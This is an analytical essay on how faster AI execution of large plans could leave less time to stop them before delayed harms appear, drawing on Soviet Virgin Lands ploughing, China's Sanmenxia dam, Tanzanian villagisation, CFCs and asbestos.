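# AI execution speed and the delay before a plan's harms appear

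## What are rollout time and harm lag?

Large plans sometimes do damage that nobody recognises until most of the work is complete. In 1954 and 1955, Soviet tractors ploughed up 33 million hectares of dry steppe for grain. By the early 1960s, as Siegelbaum recounts in *Virgin Lands Campaign*, millions of tons of its soil were blowing away. If AI systems carry out such plans many times faster, but soil still takes just as long to erode, how much more of a bad plan will they finish before anyone knows it is bad?

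An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent asked to irrigate a district might order the pipes, file the permits and book the contractors. The *principal* is the person or body whose instructions an agent or official carries out. A minister can be the principal of a land surveyor or of an AI agent. The timing problem arises even when an agent does exactly what its principal asked. Agents that disobey or report false results raise separate problems.

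### The terms on a timeline

*Rollout time* (T) is the time from the first implementation of a plan to its full extent. Three delays run alongside it. The *physical lag* is the time from an action to the damage it causes. The *detection lag* is the time from the damage to its recognition by people able to act on it. If a farmer sees salt on her field but nobody with authority over the scheme believes her, the detection lag has not ended. The *response lag* is the time from recognition until the plan is actually halted or changed.

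Physical lag plus detection lag makes the *harm lag*. Adding the response lag gives the *stopping delay* (D), counted from first implementation:

D = physical lag + detection lag + response lag

Suppose a ministry decides to irrigate a million hectares over ten years, at a steady 100,000 hectares a year. Salt buildup is a common problem with irrigation.

| Date | Event | Term |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | The first canals open | Rollout begins |
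| January 2034 | Rising groundwater carries salt to the roots, and crops on the first fields fail | Physical lag: 4 years |
| January 2036 | A soil survey convinces the ministry that its canals are the cause | Detection lag: 2 years |
| January 2037 | The ministry stops building | Response lag: 1 year |
| January 2040 | Planned completion | Rollout time: 10 years |

The harm lag is six years and the stopping delay is seven. By the time work stops, the canals reach 700,000 hectares, so the *committed share*, the fraction of the plan carried out by then, is 70 per cent.

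Now let AI agents do the same work in two years, a *speed-up factor* (s) of five. The last canal opens in January 2032, two years before the first crop fails. The salt, the survey and the ministry all keep their old dates, and the committed share is 100 per cent. Nobody in the second version is more careless or slower to react than in the first. (The example does assume that AI shortens none of the three lags, which may well be too gloomy about the survey.)

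### High modernism as a precedent

Many scholars have studied plans that went wrong even though people carried them out as ordered. In the best-known book on the subject, *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott asked why so many well-intended schemes to improve human life had ended so badly. He largely blamed what he called *high modernism*, an overconfident belief in technical progress, the mastery of nature and the rational design of society. He saw it as a faith that drew its prestige from science but lacked science's scepticism. In practice, planners imposed large schemes from above on systems they understood poorly.

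In Scott's account, a full-fledged disaster needs four elements together. The state must first simplify nature and society into a form officials can count and map, which Scott called making them "legible". Its planners must have faith in high modernism. The state must be authoritarian enough to force the plan through, and civil society must be too weak to resist.

His opening example is forestry. Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters in Prussia and Saxony worked out how to manage woodland for a steady yield of timber. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, with Norway spruce the favourite, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. The first crop grew very well, and because of such results the method became the standard for forestry schools in France, the United States and elsewhere. But a single crop could take eighty years to mature, and the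 damage became clear only after about a century, when the foresters had already planted the second crop. Production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first trees had apparently grown so well because they were living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up.

This could happen without any forester disobeying. The fault was in what the plan left out, and carrying the plan out well spread that fault more widely. Scott describes Soviet farm planning in the same way. In one western district, planners divided an 80,000-hectare scheme into thirty-two equal squares on a map, ignoring villages, rivers, hills and swamps. Land departments that knew little about the crops or the local soils received sowing quotas and filled them. An AI agent given the same map and quota would sow the same fields. On timing, the analogy between obedient officials and obedient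 agents goes no further than this, and it doesn't assume that AI systems think like bureaucrats.

Even here, the comparison is imperfect. Scott argued that formal plans depend on informal repairs that are not part of the plan. Workers can bring a factory almost to a standstill by following every rule to the letter, and he credited the sixty-year survival of the Soviet collective farms largely to improvisation, barter and grey markets. People who quietly work around a bad plan also hide how bad it is. An agent that follows a plan literally might therefore expose some organisational flaws sooner than human staff would, which would shorten the detection lag for those flaws but not for damage to forest soil.

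### The time that human execution took

More importantly, the precedent may not hold because plans that relied on human labor needed recruits, machines, paperwork and at least grudging consent, all of which took time to get.

Stalin had to send twenty-five thousand party members from the towns and factories to collectivise the farms. The steppe campaign needed more than 300,000 settlers, who became hard to find after the first wave despite high pay and bonuses, according to *Virgin Lands* (Russia's Periphery). Some of the campaign's first grain rotted on the stalk for lack of equipment, according to *Sixty years of the Virgin Lands Campaign in Russia and Kazakhstan* (Prishchepov, Petrick and colleagues, 2015).

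Paperwork could take even longer. Before a state could tax or reorganise land, it needed uniform measures and a map of who held what. Scott wrote that each of these took a long and costly campaign against determined resistance from peasants and from local power-holders, who exploited rivalries among officials. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Scott's work cites the example of permanent surnames, which reached the poorest and most remote parts of Tuscany only in the seventeenth century.

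The consent of the people affected also mattered. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved five million farmers and their families into planned villages, often onto poor soil or far from their fields. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of the book, the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) finds few bright spots in the story. He lists the weakness of the Tanzanian state and the peasants' flight, smuggling and foot-dragging, which together made the scheme less destructive than it might have been.

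Nobody designed this friction as a safeguard, but it could act as one by lengthening the rollout time, so that part of the plan was still undone when its harms became known. An AI agent does not need to recruit staff and does not tire of paperwork, but it is less clear how much friction this removes, since concrete still has to set and villagers can still refuse to move.

The historical cases also suggest that the worry about AI speed has limits. People ploughed the steppe in two years and moved much of rural Tanzania's population in about three, without AI. Where a determined state could already carry out most of a plan before its harms appeared, faster execution makes little difference, because the committed share was close to 100 per cent anyway. The worry is greatest for plans that used to be slow. Slowness helped, though, only when somebody used the time to look for harms and was then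 willing to stop. Scott found it remarkable how long Soviet faith in giant farms persisted despite the evidence against them.

### Who has already pointed to speed

Raghavan and Schneier (2024) have already argued that speed separates the new planning from the old. In *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, they say that software now reduces the world to categories and acts on them, as Scott's officials did. One of their examples is the "ghost kitchen", a restaurant that exists for its customers only as an online menu. "What has changed is their speed and their ubiquity," they write of the officials' methods. By ubiquity they mean that governments and large firms once held the power to see the world in this way, whereas AI gives everybody the power to act on it. In this report's terms, the added speed shortens rollouts and the ubiquity increases the number of principals.

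They add that people increasingly rely on software to make the world legible, and that the resulting picture may make sense to some other system "but not to the person who actually is in charge". This could make damage slower to notice. They object mainly to the abstraction itself, though, which they expect to fail at any speed. On that view, speed matters because it determines how far the failure has gone by the time it shows.

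The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes their remark about speed in *High Modernism made our world* (2024), an essay written just after Scott's death, but he is less sure that the new tools will repeat the old mistakes. Scott contrasted the rule-bound knowledge of engineers with *metis*, the practical skill that people gain only by long experience of a particular place or craft. Farrell observes that large language models are neither. He leaves open whether they will capture some tacit knowledge that official categories missed or make the old problems worse. If they do capture it, fewer flawed plans will reach execution, a gain that could not be seen in the historical record.

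Some automated systems also adjust themselves as they run. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, by Farrell and Fourcade, compares machine learning to a bureaucracy, because it classifies people and things, and to a market, because it reallocates through feedback. A Soviet sowing plan had much less feedback. But feedback can correct only for damage that already shows in the data, and in the irrigation example no crop fails until 2034.

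### The dispute over Scott's thesis

Scott's critics accept most of his accounts of disasters but dispute the conclusions he drew from them. DeLong thinks the case against central planning is right but old, since Friedrich Hayek and other Austrian economists had argued before the Second World War that no planning board could gather the local knowledge scattered among many people. DeLong is harsher about Scott's claim that standardisation by markets does the same kind of harm, which he calls undemonstrated at best. People buy the tasteless tomatoes bred for machine picking because they are cheap, and farming of that sort feeds rich countries with very few farmers.

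He also asks why the book opens with German forests rather than with the English farmers who, a century or so earlier, had used systematic experiment to find crop rotations they could sustain. The question is awkward because the book collects failures. Such a collection can show how large schemes fail but not what fraction of them fail, so it gives no basis for estimating the failure rate of AI-run projects.

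Other objections came in a 2010 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound. The economist Don Boudreaux argued that standard names and measures let far more people coordinate, specialise and share risk. An American can borrow from strangers partly because the state once gave her a Social Security number. But he admitted he could not say whether the benefits of standardisation outweighed its harms. DeLong replied "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the suggestion that local arrangements protect people from a blundering state. He gave the example of the Roman emperor Justinian, who could not protect tenants from beatings by great landlords' hired soldiers because he could not see clearly what the landlords were doing in the countryside. Farrell, who admires Scott, grants that modern life depends on abstractions such as standard names and measures, and that Scott never offered a compelling alternative.

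Much of the reply is already in the book. Scott wrote that he was "emphatically not making a blanket case" against planning. The simplifications he described also support welfare and citizenship, and high modernism could spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. He opposed planning that shuts out local knowledge. These points are a fairly good answer to the charge that he was hostile to planning, but a weaker defence of his claim about markets, where DeLong has the better argument.

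The timing problem remains either way, because it requires only that some plans cause delayed harms that their planners missed. Even a firm believer in standardisation can accept that. The critics do show that speed will also bring forward the benefits of good plans, so a faster executor is not bad in itself.

### Harm that the principal accepted

Late discovery does not explain some of the worst cases in this literature. According to Scott, historians who agree on little else agree that Soviet collectivisation was meant above all to secure the seizure of grain. The state paid about a fifth of the market price and arrested peasants who would not deliver. High estimates put the deaths at around ten million. DeLong notes that the policy nevertheless worked from Stalin's point of view, since it gave the state control over the harvest and broke the countryside politically. *Book Review* makes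 the broader point that many such schemes failed in their humanitarian aims but succeeded as instruments of control.

We can tell the two problems apart by asking whether the principal would have stopped if somebody had shown him the damage on the first day. The irrigation ministry would have stopped, so its losses depend on how the rollout time compares with the stopping delay. Stalin had reports of peasant resistance from the start and pressed on. A slower campaign might have given the victims more time to hide grain or flee, but he would not have learned anything that made him change the order.

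Many real decisions fall in between. A ministry may hear a warning about salt, put the chance that it is right at one in ten, and build anyway. Proof that the warning was right could still change the ministry's mind, so it matters a great deal when that proof arrives.

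## How far had past plans spread before their damage was recognised?

Three large twentieth-century plans are dated well enough to show how late proof of harm can come: the ploughing of the Soviet steppe, the Sanmenxia dam on China's Yellow River, and the resettlement of rural Tanzania. In each case, someone objected before the work was far along.

### The Virgin Lands campaign

In February 1954 the Soviet party leader Nikita Khrushchev called for grain to be planted on 13 million hectares of virgin and fallow land within two years, according to *The Transformation of the Steppe* (Bratcher, 2025), a history of farming and herding in Kazakhstan. The target soon rose to 30 million hectares and later to 40 million. Prishchepov and colleagues give figures for each year's ploughing.

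| Year | Newly ploughed (million ha) | Running total (million ha) | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 11 | 11 | Surveyors follow the tractors; good first harvest |
| 1955 | 19 | 30 | Scientists warn of erosion in February; summer drought |
| 1956 | 5.6 | 35.6 | Record harvest |
| 1957 | 3 | 38.6 | A run of droughts begins; expansion almost stops |

Accounts disagree about how much land the Soviet Virgin Lands campaign ploughed in 1954, its first year. Siegelbaum gives 19 million hectares, with 14 million more in 1955. By the end of that second year, the campaign had ploughed between 30 and 33 million hectares. Lower totals elsewhere usually refer to a smaller area. *Long-term agricultural land-cover change and potential for cropland expansion* (Kraemer, 2015) estimates about 23 million hectares by 1963, but only for northern Kazakhstan, and the campaign also covered large parts of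 Russia.

Kazakhstan's leaders were the first to resist, approving just 134,000 extra hectares of wheat in October 1953. Khrushchev bypassed them by inviting district officials to Moscow but nobody from the republic's capital. Under this pressure, the republic's scientists raised their estimate to 2.5 million hectares, spread over four or five years from 1955. Khrushchev still thought this was too little. In February 1954 he dismissed the Kazakh party leader, Zhumabai Shaiakhmetov, and the republic adopted a target of 6.3 million hectares.

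Shaiakhmetov objected that ploughing would take pasture from Kazakh herders, not that it would cause dust storms. In Moscow, Georgy Malenkov, who was competing with Khrushchev to succeed Stalin, called the plan an opportunistic adventure. He wanted to plough only 20 million hectares and put more resources into raising yields. Prishchepov and colleagues think, in hindsight, that Malenkov's plan would probably have been better, but Khrushchev could easily discount advice from a rival. The more relevant objection came from scientists, who by Bratcher's account had been warning since the 1920s that turning over the soil was risky in such a dry place.

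Farms ploughed land faster than surveyors could map it. The goal, as Bratcher puts it, was to "plant first and survey the land later". Most farms had to rely on a soil map from 1933 at a scale of 1:2,000,000, on which a new state farm of 30,000 hectares covered less than one square centimetre. Nearly a thousand specialists spent 1954 collecting better data, but Mazhitova, Isakhan and Bektursyn (2021), in *Environmental Consequences of Virgin Land Development in Kazakhstan*, found from archives in the capital that half of the main ploughing region had no detailed base map until 1961 or 1962. Meanwhile, farms mistakenly ploughed salty and easily eroded soils, and later had to abandon fields as a result.

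When the specialists met in Moscow in February 1955 to compare results, they warned that low rainfall and strong winds would erode the soil. One of them, V. D. Kisliakov, said that applying a single system of farming everywhere could only cause harm. Another, N. N. Rozov, complained that no government body was responsible for surveying land quality. But Bratcher describes the tone as positive and mentions no call for a halt. The speakers treated the climate as a constraint that more data and better methods would overcome. Tractors ploughed more land in 1955 than in any other year, at least on the figures in the table.

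By then the damage had begun in some places. Alexander Baraev directed the grain research institute that the government founded on the steppe in 1956. Mussagaliyeva and Mussabekova (2020), in *Activities of the All-Union Research Institute of Grain Farming*, quote his recollection that wind erosion started in the first year of ploughing on the light soils of Pavlodar and some other regions. On heavier soils it did serious damage only in the early 1960s, after the ground had lost its natural structure. The delay between ploughing and damage was therefore a year or less on some fields and about six years on others.

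The early losses could have served as a warning for the heavier soils. In Pavlodar, wind erosion damaged an average of 187,500 hectares of crops a year between 1955 and 1960. That was a large area for one region but a small one beside the campaign's 30 million hectares. Meanwhile, the new lands produced 64 million tonnes of grain in 1956, a harvest they did not match even in the better years that followed. With the ploughing nearly done, an official who judged the campaign by its harvest had good reason to be pleased.

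Expansion almost stopped in 1957, probably for reasons other than the damage. Prishchepov and colleagues attribute this to drought and to the huge area that farms had ploughed but not yet sown, and the campaign had already met its goal of 30 million hectares. Official recognition of the erosion began later, in February 1958, when the first all-Union conference on wind erosion told Baraev's institute to draw up a research programme. By then farms had ploughed nearly 90 per cent of the land that the campaign would cover by 1964.

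The research programme did not soon lead to a change of policy. Dust storms struck in 1960, and in 1962 hurricane-force winds carried soil hundreds and sometimes thousands of kilometres. Pavlodar's grain yield fell from 1.02 tonnes per hectare in 1958 to 0.45 in 1962 and 0.17 in 1963. Erosion does not fully explain the 1963 yield, because drought that year ruined harvests in Ukraine and along the Volga as well. The Soviet government paid 372 tonnes of gold for foreign grain in 1963.

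Only then, according to Bratcher, did Khrushchev tacitly accept that Baraev's methods deserved investment. The institute had concluded that farmers could reliably protect the soil only by giving up the plough, cutting the ground with flat blades instead and leaving the stubble on top. Canadian scientists had worked on the same problem since the 1930s, and *The Soviet Dust Bowl and the Canadian Erosion Experience* (Elie, 2015) examines the Canadian experience. Part of the answer was already known in the Soviet Union. In October 1954 the agronomist Terentii Mal'tsev told a national meeting that turning over the topsoil every year destroyed the processes that formed it, and he recommended ploughing deeply only once in four or five years. Khrushchev quickly took up Mal'tsev's system, but for its promise of more frequent grain crops.

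The party removed Khrushchev in 1964, about ten years after ploughing began, and his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, turned many of Khrushchev's late ideas into state policy. The government changed farming methods but did not abandon the land, since hundreds of thousands of settlers now lived on it. Some of the changes seem to have worked. Kazakhstan's average wheat yield rose from 0.71 tonnes per hectare in 1954–64 to 0.89 in 1965–90, though heavier fertiliser use must account for part of the gain. The farmed area kept growing until the late 1970s, often onto barely suitable land.

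### How much of the steppe eroded?

Estimates of the eroded area range from under one million hectares to more than ten million, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | Where and when | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million of 40 million ha | Virgin Lands, no date | Arable land that wind erosion damaged | Prishchepov and colleagues |
| More than half of arable land | Northern Kazakhstan, no date | Wind erosion of any degree | Mazhitova and colleagues |
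| Almost 1 million ha | Northern Kazakhstan, no date | Arable land that erosion devastated | Mazhitova and colleagues |
| About 1.5 million ha | Pavlodar, spring 1962 | All affected land; the soil itself suffered on 275,000 ha | Mussagaliyeva and Mussabekova |
| 2 million ha | Pavlodar, 1963 | All exposed land; erosion was strong on 750,000 ha | Mazhitova and colleagues |

The 1962 figures for Pavlodar may help reconcile the other estimates. Less than a fifth of the land affected by erosion that spring had damaged soil. If the ratio was roughly similar elsewhere, "more than half" for any degree of erosion and "almost a million hectares" for devastated land could both be about right. The estimate of 7 million hectares is harder to interpret. Prishchepov and colleagues apply it to the Russian part of the campaign, but their own figure of 40 million hectares covers Russia and Kazakhstan together.

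Another reported figure is 8 million of the 25 million hectares ploughed. This is the area of salty and sandy soil that farms should never have ploughed, whether or not it blew away.

The farms' own records are not a reliable guide either. At the end of 1963, two regions wrote off 104,500 hectares as no longer arable. A soil inspector, V. S. Negovsky, reported that a significant part of this land could still grow crops with the right treatment. Mazhitova and colleagues quote his complaint that the fight against erosion had been reduced to requests to write land off. So officials could overstate damage when it was convenient, as well as overlook it.

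### The Sanmenxia dam

Before the Sanmenxia Dam was built, the Yellow River carried an average of 1.57 billion tonnes of silt a year past the site. Soviet engineers designed the dam, and the planners counted on soil conservation upstream to reduce the silt. Huang Wanli, a hydrologist at Tsinghua University, opposed the project at a planning meeting in 1957. He expected silt to settle behind the dam, raise the bed of the Wei River, a tributary, and move the floods upstream. When he lost, he asked the builders to at least leave open the outlets at the foot of the dam so that operators could flush the silt through. The builders filled the outlets with concrete, and the authorities branded Huang a rightist.

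His forecast soon came true. The reservoir began to fill in September 1960, and *Case Study* (Wu, Wang and Xia, 2007) reports that severe silting was evident immediately. Engineers track the silting at Tongguan, a narrow stretch 113.5 kilometres above the dam, just below the point where the Wei joins the Yellow River. To estimate the height of the riverbed, they record the water level there at a fixed flow of 1,000 cubic metres per second. By March 1962 this level had risen by 4.5 metres. Silt had spread into the lower Wei, threatening farms, factories and the city of Xi'an, and the authorities thought they might have to move another million people.

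The operators reacted within eighteen months of the first filling, which was fast compared with the response on the steppe. They stopped storing water year-round and held back only floods. But the dam could not release floodwater quickly enough, so silt kept settling. Deposits between Tongguan and the dam grew from 2 billion cubic metres in autumn 1962 to 3.7 billion in autumn 1964, after a year in which the river brought far more silt than usual. Between 1965 and 1973 engineers rebuilt the dam with larger outlets and reopened some outlets that the original builders had plugged. In autumn 1973 the level at Tongguan was 2 metres lower than four years earlier, but still 3.2 metres higher than in autumn 1960. Since 1974 the operators have stored the fairly clear water of the dry season and lowered the reservoir in the flood season to wash the silt out.

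This plan could not have been stopped halfway, as ploughing the steppe could, because half a dam stores no water. The first silt settled only after the dam was finished, and that would have been true even if construction had taken thirty years. AI agents that built a dam faster would therefore bring the damage forward but not increase it. The reservoir, however, could be filled gradually. If the operators had kept the water low for the first few years, they would probably have trapped less silt and still have learned that Huang was right.

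### How long the river took to respond

At Sanmenxia, unlike in most cases, the physical lag has also been measured. Wu and colleagues used records mostly from 1969 to 2001 to estimate how long the river takes to adjust when its flow or the dam's operation changes. They found four different answers, depending on what they measured.

The riverbed at Tongguan rises or falls about two years after silt builds up or washes out in the reservoir below it, as the slope of the bed gradually adjusts from the lower reservoir towards Tongguan. In 1974 and 1975, silt was building up again near the dam while the bed at Tongguan was still sinking. In 1978 and 1979, the river was clearing silt from the lower reservoir, but the bed at Tongguan continued to rise.

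The volume of silt in the reservoir depends on water flow and dam operation in the current year and the previous three to four years. Each flood acts on the bed left by earlier floods, so one season's operation cannot undo several seasons of silting. The reservoir's level in a single year explains 36 per cent of the variation in silt volume, while a five-year weighted average of the level explains 89 per cent.

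The height of the riverbed at Tongguan depends on the last six years of river flow. High flows scour the bed and low flows leave silt behind, and the effects accumulate. Wu and colleagues give the latest year the most weight, 6/21 of the total, and the oldest year 1/21. By their equation, if the annual flow fell from 40 to 20 billion cubic metres and stayed there, the bed would eventually rise by 1.36 metres. Only 0.39 metres of that would appear in the first year, and just under a metre by the third.

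The longest period is for the first stretch below Tongguan, where the slope of the riverbed follows the reservoir's average level over seven years. The reservoir's still water does not directly reach this stretch, so the dam affects it mainly through silt that spreads slowly upstream.

These periods overlap, so they can't be added together. They also don't measure the time until the first harm, which took months to appear. They matter for detection and repair. An engineer who sees a bad reading at Tongguan may be looking at the result of decisions made five years ago, and one who changes how the dam is operated may see little improvement for several years and wrongly conclude that the change has failed. Researchers had disagreed for decades about how much the river's flow and the reservoir's level each mattered, and Wu and colleagues think this was partly because nobody had allowed for the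 delay.

### Villagisation in Tanzania

Nyerere's resettlement of Tanzania's farmers started as a voluntary programme. In 1967 he wrote that socialist villages could succeed only with willing members and that government should not try to create such villages by force. By 1973 only about two million people, roughly 15 per cent of the population, lived in them. That November he announced that everybody in the countryside must live in one by the end of 1976.

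Scott counts five million people moved over the next three years, or about 4,500 a day. The government's figure for 1977 was about 13 million villagers, but it included many people who had stayed where they were, in settlements that officials simply registered as villages. Officials often chose sites along main roads, which made the villages easy to reach and supply. In some districts they sent trucks for people's belongings and burned the old houses so that nobody would return.

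The first damage came during the move, when families lost standing crops and stored food. Within a year, the harm was visible in national figures. Farmers sold far less maize to the state in 1974 and 1975 than before the campaign, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain. Scott cites Nyerere's remark that the 1.2 billion shillings spent on food imports would have bought a cow for every family in the country.

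But drought struck in the same years, as it had on the steppe in 1963. An official who believed in the villages could blame the weather, and nobody could have proved him wrong from the national harvest alone. Other effects took longer to appear. Scott argued that the farmers' knowledge applied to particular fields, and that moving the farmers even a short distance could make much of it useless. A family would need several seasons on new soil to find out how much it had lost. The soil around a crowded village also wears out faster than the soil around scattered homesteads, but this still takes years.

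Nyerere reviewed the policy in 1977, ten years after launching it. He admitted that officials had made mistakes in carrying it out, but he kept the villages. The government never halted the campaign, which ended because it had reached its goal. During the 1980s, as the state relaxed its control, many families drifted back towards their old land.

A Tanzanian farmer knew on the first day that her new field was two hours from her house, whereas engineers at Sanmenxia had to measure the silt at Tongguan to detect the damage. The detection lag in Tanzania came almost entirely from the distance between her and anybody with the power to stop the campaign, so faster sensors or better surveys would not have removed it.

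### Completion before recognition

| | Virgin Lands | Sanmenxia | Tanzanian villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Spring 1954 | Construction 1957; filling September 1960 | November 1973 |
| Main spread | 30 million ha by the end of 1955 | Dam complete in 1960 | At least 5 million people moved by the end of 1976 |
| First warning | 1920s; again in February 1955 | 1957 | 1967 |
| First damage | 1954–55 on light soils; early 1960s on heavier ones | Within months of filling | During the moves |
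| Official recognition | 1958 by a scientific conference; about 1963 by Khrushchev | By March 1962 | 1977, in part |
| Response | Anti-erosion farming from about 1964 | New operation 1962; rebuilding 1965–73 | No halt; families drift back in the 1980s |
| Share complete at recognition | Nearly 90% in 1958 | 100% | About 100% |

Human administrations could already finish a plan, or very nearly finish it, before they recognised the harm, but speed still made a difference. When the soil scientists met in February 1955, tractors had ploughed 11 million of the 38.6 million hectares they would reach by 1957. Khrushchev could have spared more than 70 per cent of the land by stopping then (or about half, if Siegelbaum's figure for 1954 is right), but he did not. If AI agents had ploughed the whole area in a single season, the work would already have been finished when the scientists met.

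The warnings are harder to learn from than they seem. Huang identified the mechanism and the river that would be harmed, but the scientists in Moscow were vaguer and expected to solve the problem, and Shaiakhmetov was worried about a different one. Officials also hear many warnings that turn out to be wrong, and histories of disasters seldom record those. In 1957 a Chinese minister could not have known that Huang was the critic to believe, but he could have followed Huang's proposal to leave the outlets open, a cheap precaution that would have been useful even to people who doubted him.

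## Why does damage take years to show, and can AI shorten the wait?

If AI agents can dig canals five times faster, other AI systems may be able to detect the resulting salt buildup sooner. How much sooner depends on why the damage takes so long to appear, and there are at least six possible reasons.

### Six causes of delay

Some harms build up in small amounts, like the silt at Tongguan. The best-documented example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. When scientists measured the two most common CFCs in 1971, almost all of the gas ever made was still in the air (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014, *The Antarctic ozone hole*). These two gases have atmospheric lifetimes of 52 and 102 years, because only about 1 per cent of the atmosphere's mass rises high enough each year for sunlight to break them apart. The breakdown releases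 chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Air also takes five to seven years to travel from the tropics to the ozone layer over Antarctica. So the first damage there appears years after a release, and much of the rest appears decades after.

Faster execution can shorten part of the physical lag for harms that accumulate. If factories had released thirty years' worth of CFCs in six, the gases would have reached a harmful concentration sooner, but the air would still have taken five to seven years to get to Antarctica.

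Other systems change little under pressure until they reach a threshold, and then change quickly. Heavy soils on the steppe held together for about six years before they lost their structure. Climate scientists worry that the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north might weaken abruptly if enough fresh water entered the ocean. The wait has no typical length, because it depends on how far the system starts from its threshold and how hard people push it. For the Atlantic, *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) gives twenty to fifty years as an example of a useful forecasting period, and adds that a large effect may arrive well after a system has crossed its threshold.

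A plan can also create a weakness that does no harm until something else happens. Ploughing, for example, can leave land vulnerable to drought and strong wind. If the drought comes once in ten years on average, the average wait is ten years, but the drought could come in the first season or not for thirty years.

Asbestos fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. The disease typically appears at least thirty years after a person first breathes in the fibres, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026*. *Prognosis and prognostic factors of patients with mesothelioma*, a study of 1,353 Dutch patients, found a median delay of 49 years, with a range of 19 to 78. British industry used asbestos widely between 1950 and 1980. Mesothelioma killed about 2,500 people a year in Great Britain during the 2010s,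 ten times as many as in the early 1970s, and it still killed 2,146 in 2024.

Other effects appear only after a generation has aged. If a government changes class sizes for six-year-olds in the hope of raising their adult earnings, nobody can observe what they earn at thirty for another twenty-four years. If a pension scheme underpays its members, someone who joins at twenty-five could wait forty years before receiving the first low payment.

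Finally, a plan may do well at first for the same reason that it later fails. Prussia's spruce plantations grew fast by using up old soil, and the fast growth hid the problem for about a century. Online, the same pattern can take two years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what experts from 15 online platforms know about long-run effects. In one experiment, Facebook switched off some of its measures against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, and Facebook showed them about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active.

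Such reversals seem to be rare, at least online. Most of the experts agreed, and Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect had changed direction. But platforms tend to test modest changes to products they already know well, and their "long run" is often a few months.

### What observation can shorten

Better observation can shorten the detection lag, but it cannot make a cancer grow faster or bring a drought forward. (Researchers can sometimes stage a trigger on purpose, for instance by drying a plot of soil and blowing air across it.) The detection lag can even be negative, if people recognise a harm before it happens. If readings of rising groundwater had convinced the irrigation ministry two years before the first crops failed, its detection lag would have been minus two years and its stopping delay three years instead of seven. That is a large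 gain, but AI agents would still finish the canals a year before those three years were up.

To get such a warning, somebody has to measure a thing that changes before the damage appears.

| Cause of delay | Example | Wait for the damage | What changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow accumulation | CFCs | Years to decades | Chlorine in the upper atmosphere |
| Threshold | Atlantic currents | No typical length | Speed of recovery from small disturbances |
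| Rare trigger | Drought on ploughed land | About 10 years for a one-in-ten-year drought | Condition of the soil |
| Biological latency | Asbestos | 30 to 50 years | Fibres in the lungs |
| Ageing of a generation | Class sizes | 20 years or more | Test scores |
| Early success | Spruce plantations; low-quality posts | A century; up to 2 years | Soil nutrients; users' trust |

Most of these signs are easier to identify afterwards. Asbestos in the lungs turned out to be a good one. The Health and Safety Executive reports that the amount fell steadily from people born in 1945 to those born in 1965, closely matching the fall in their rates of mesothelioma up to age fifty. But researchers could confirm the match only after some of those people had died.

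### Predicting damage from a model

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, years before anyone observed the loss. They were right about the cause, and their warning had some effect. Plans to phase out the gases had started before anyone discovered the ozone hole, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* by the NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters (2018).

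Forecasters did much worse on the size, place and date of the damage. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the world would lose 5 to 9 per cent of its ozone over a hundred years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate. Three years later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over Antarctica had already dropped by about 30 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a global average and the other covers one place in one month, but no study had predicted a loss over Antarctica. Molina told the Academy of Achievement that he and Rowland had made only "a very general prediction" and that the Antarctic result surprised them.

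The models lacked the reactions that happen on cloud particles. Scientists thought most of the chlorine would stay locked in two compounds that do not react with ozone. But in the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form below −80 °C even in very dry air, and on their particles these compounds turn into chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, sunlight splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which by early October have destroyed nearly all the ozone between about 16 and 20 kilometres up. Explorers had reported such clouds since around 1900, but nobody had understood their importance.

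An AI system that had read the expedition reports alongside the chemistry might have asked about the clouds sooner, but it probably could not have answered the question from reading alone. Scientists needed new laboratory measurements and flights into the Antarctic stratosphere to explain the hole, and they made these only after its discovery.

Models are far more useful once they include the right mechanism. Douglass and colleagues describe simulations of a world in which CFC use kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In those simulations, October ozone over Antarctica in 2060 is less than a sixth of what scientists now expect.

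Machine learning can reduce the computing time needed to search such models. The Atlantic currents rarely collapse in a simulation, so researchers use algorithms that pick out the runs heading towards collapse and focus computing time on those. Du Plessis and colleagues report that one group trained a model to rank the runs, which made the search more efficient and accurate. Another group applied rare-event methods to a very simple model of the ocean and estimated a 15 per cent chance of a partial collapse in the next hundred years.

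However, a better search finds only what the model contains. In 1982 it would have found more ways the world could lose 5 to 9 per cent of its ozone, but none involving Antarctic clouds. An error estimate calculated from the same model would also have missed the effect of those clouds.

### Remote sensing and continuous monitoring

People can monitor for damage without understanding its mechanism, but they have to trust the readings. NASA's software flagged the satellite readings that showed the ozone hole because its reference profiles covered only 200 to 650 Dobson units, a measure of how much ozone lies overhead. Staff noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days. Bhartia and McPeters reject the popular story that the software threw the data away.

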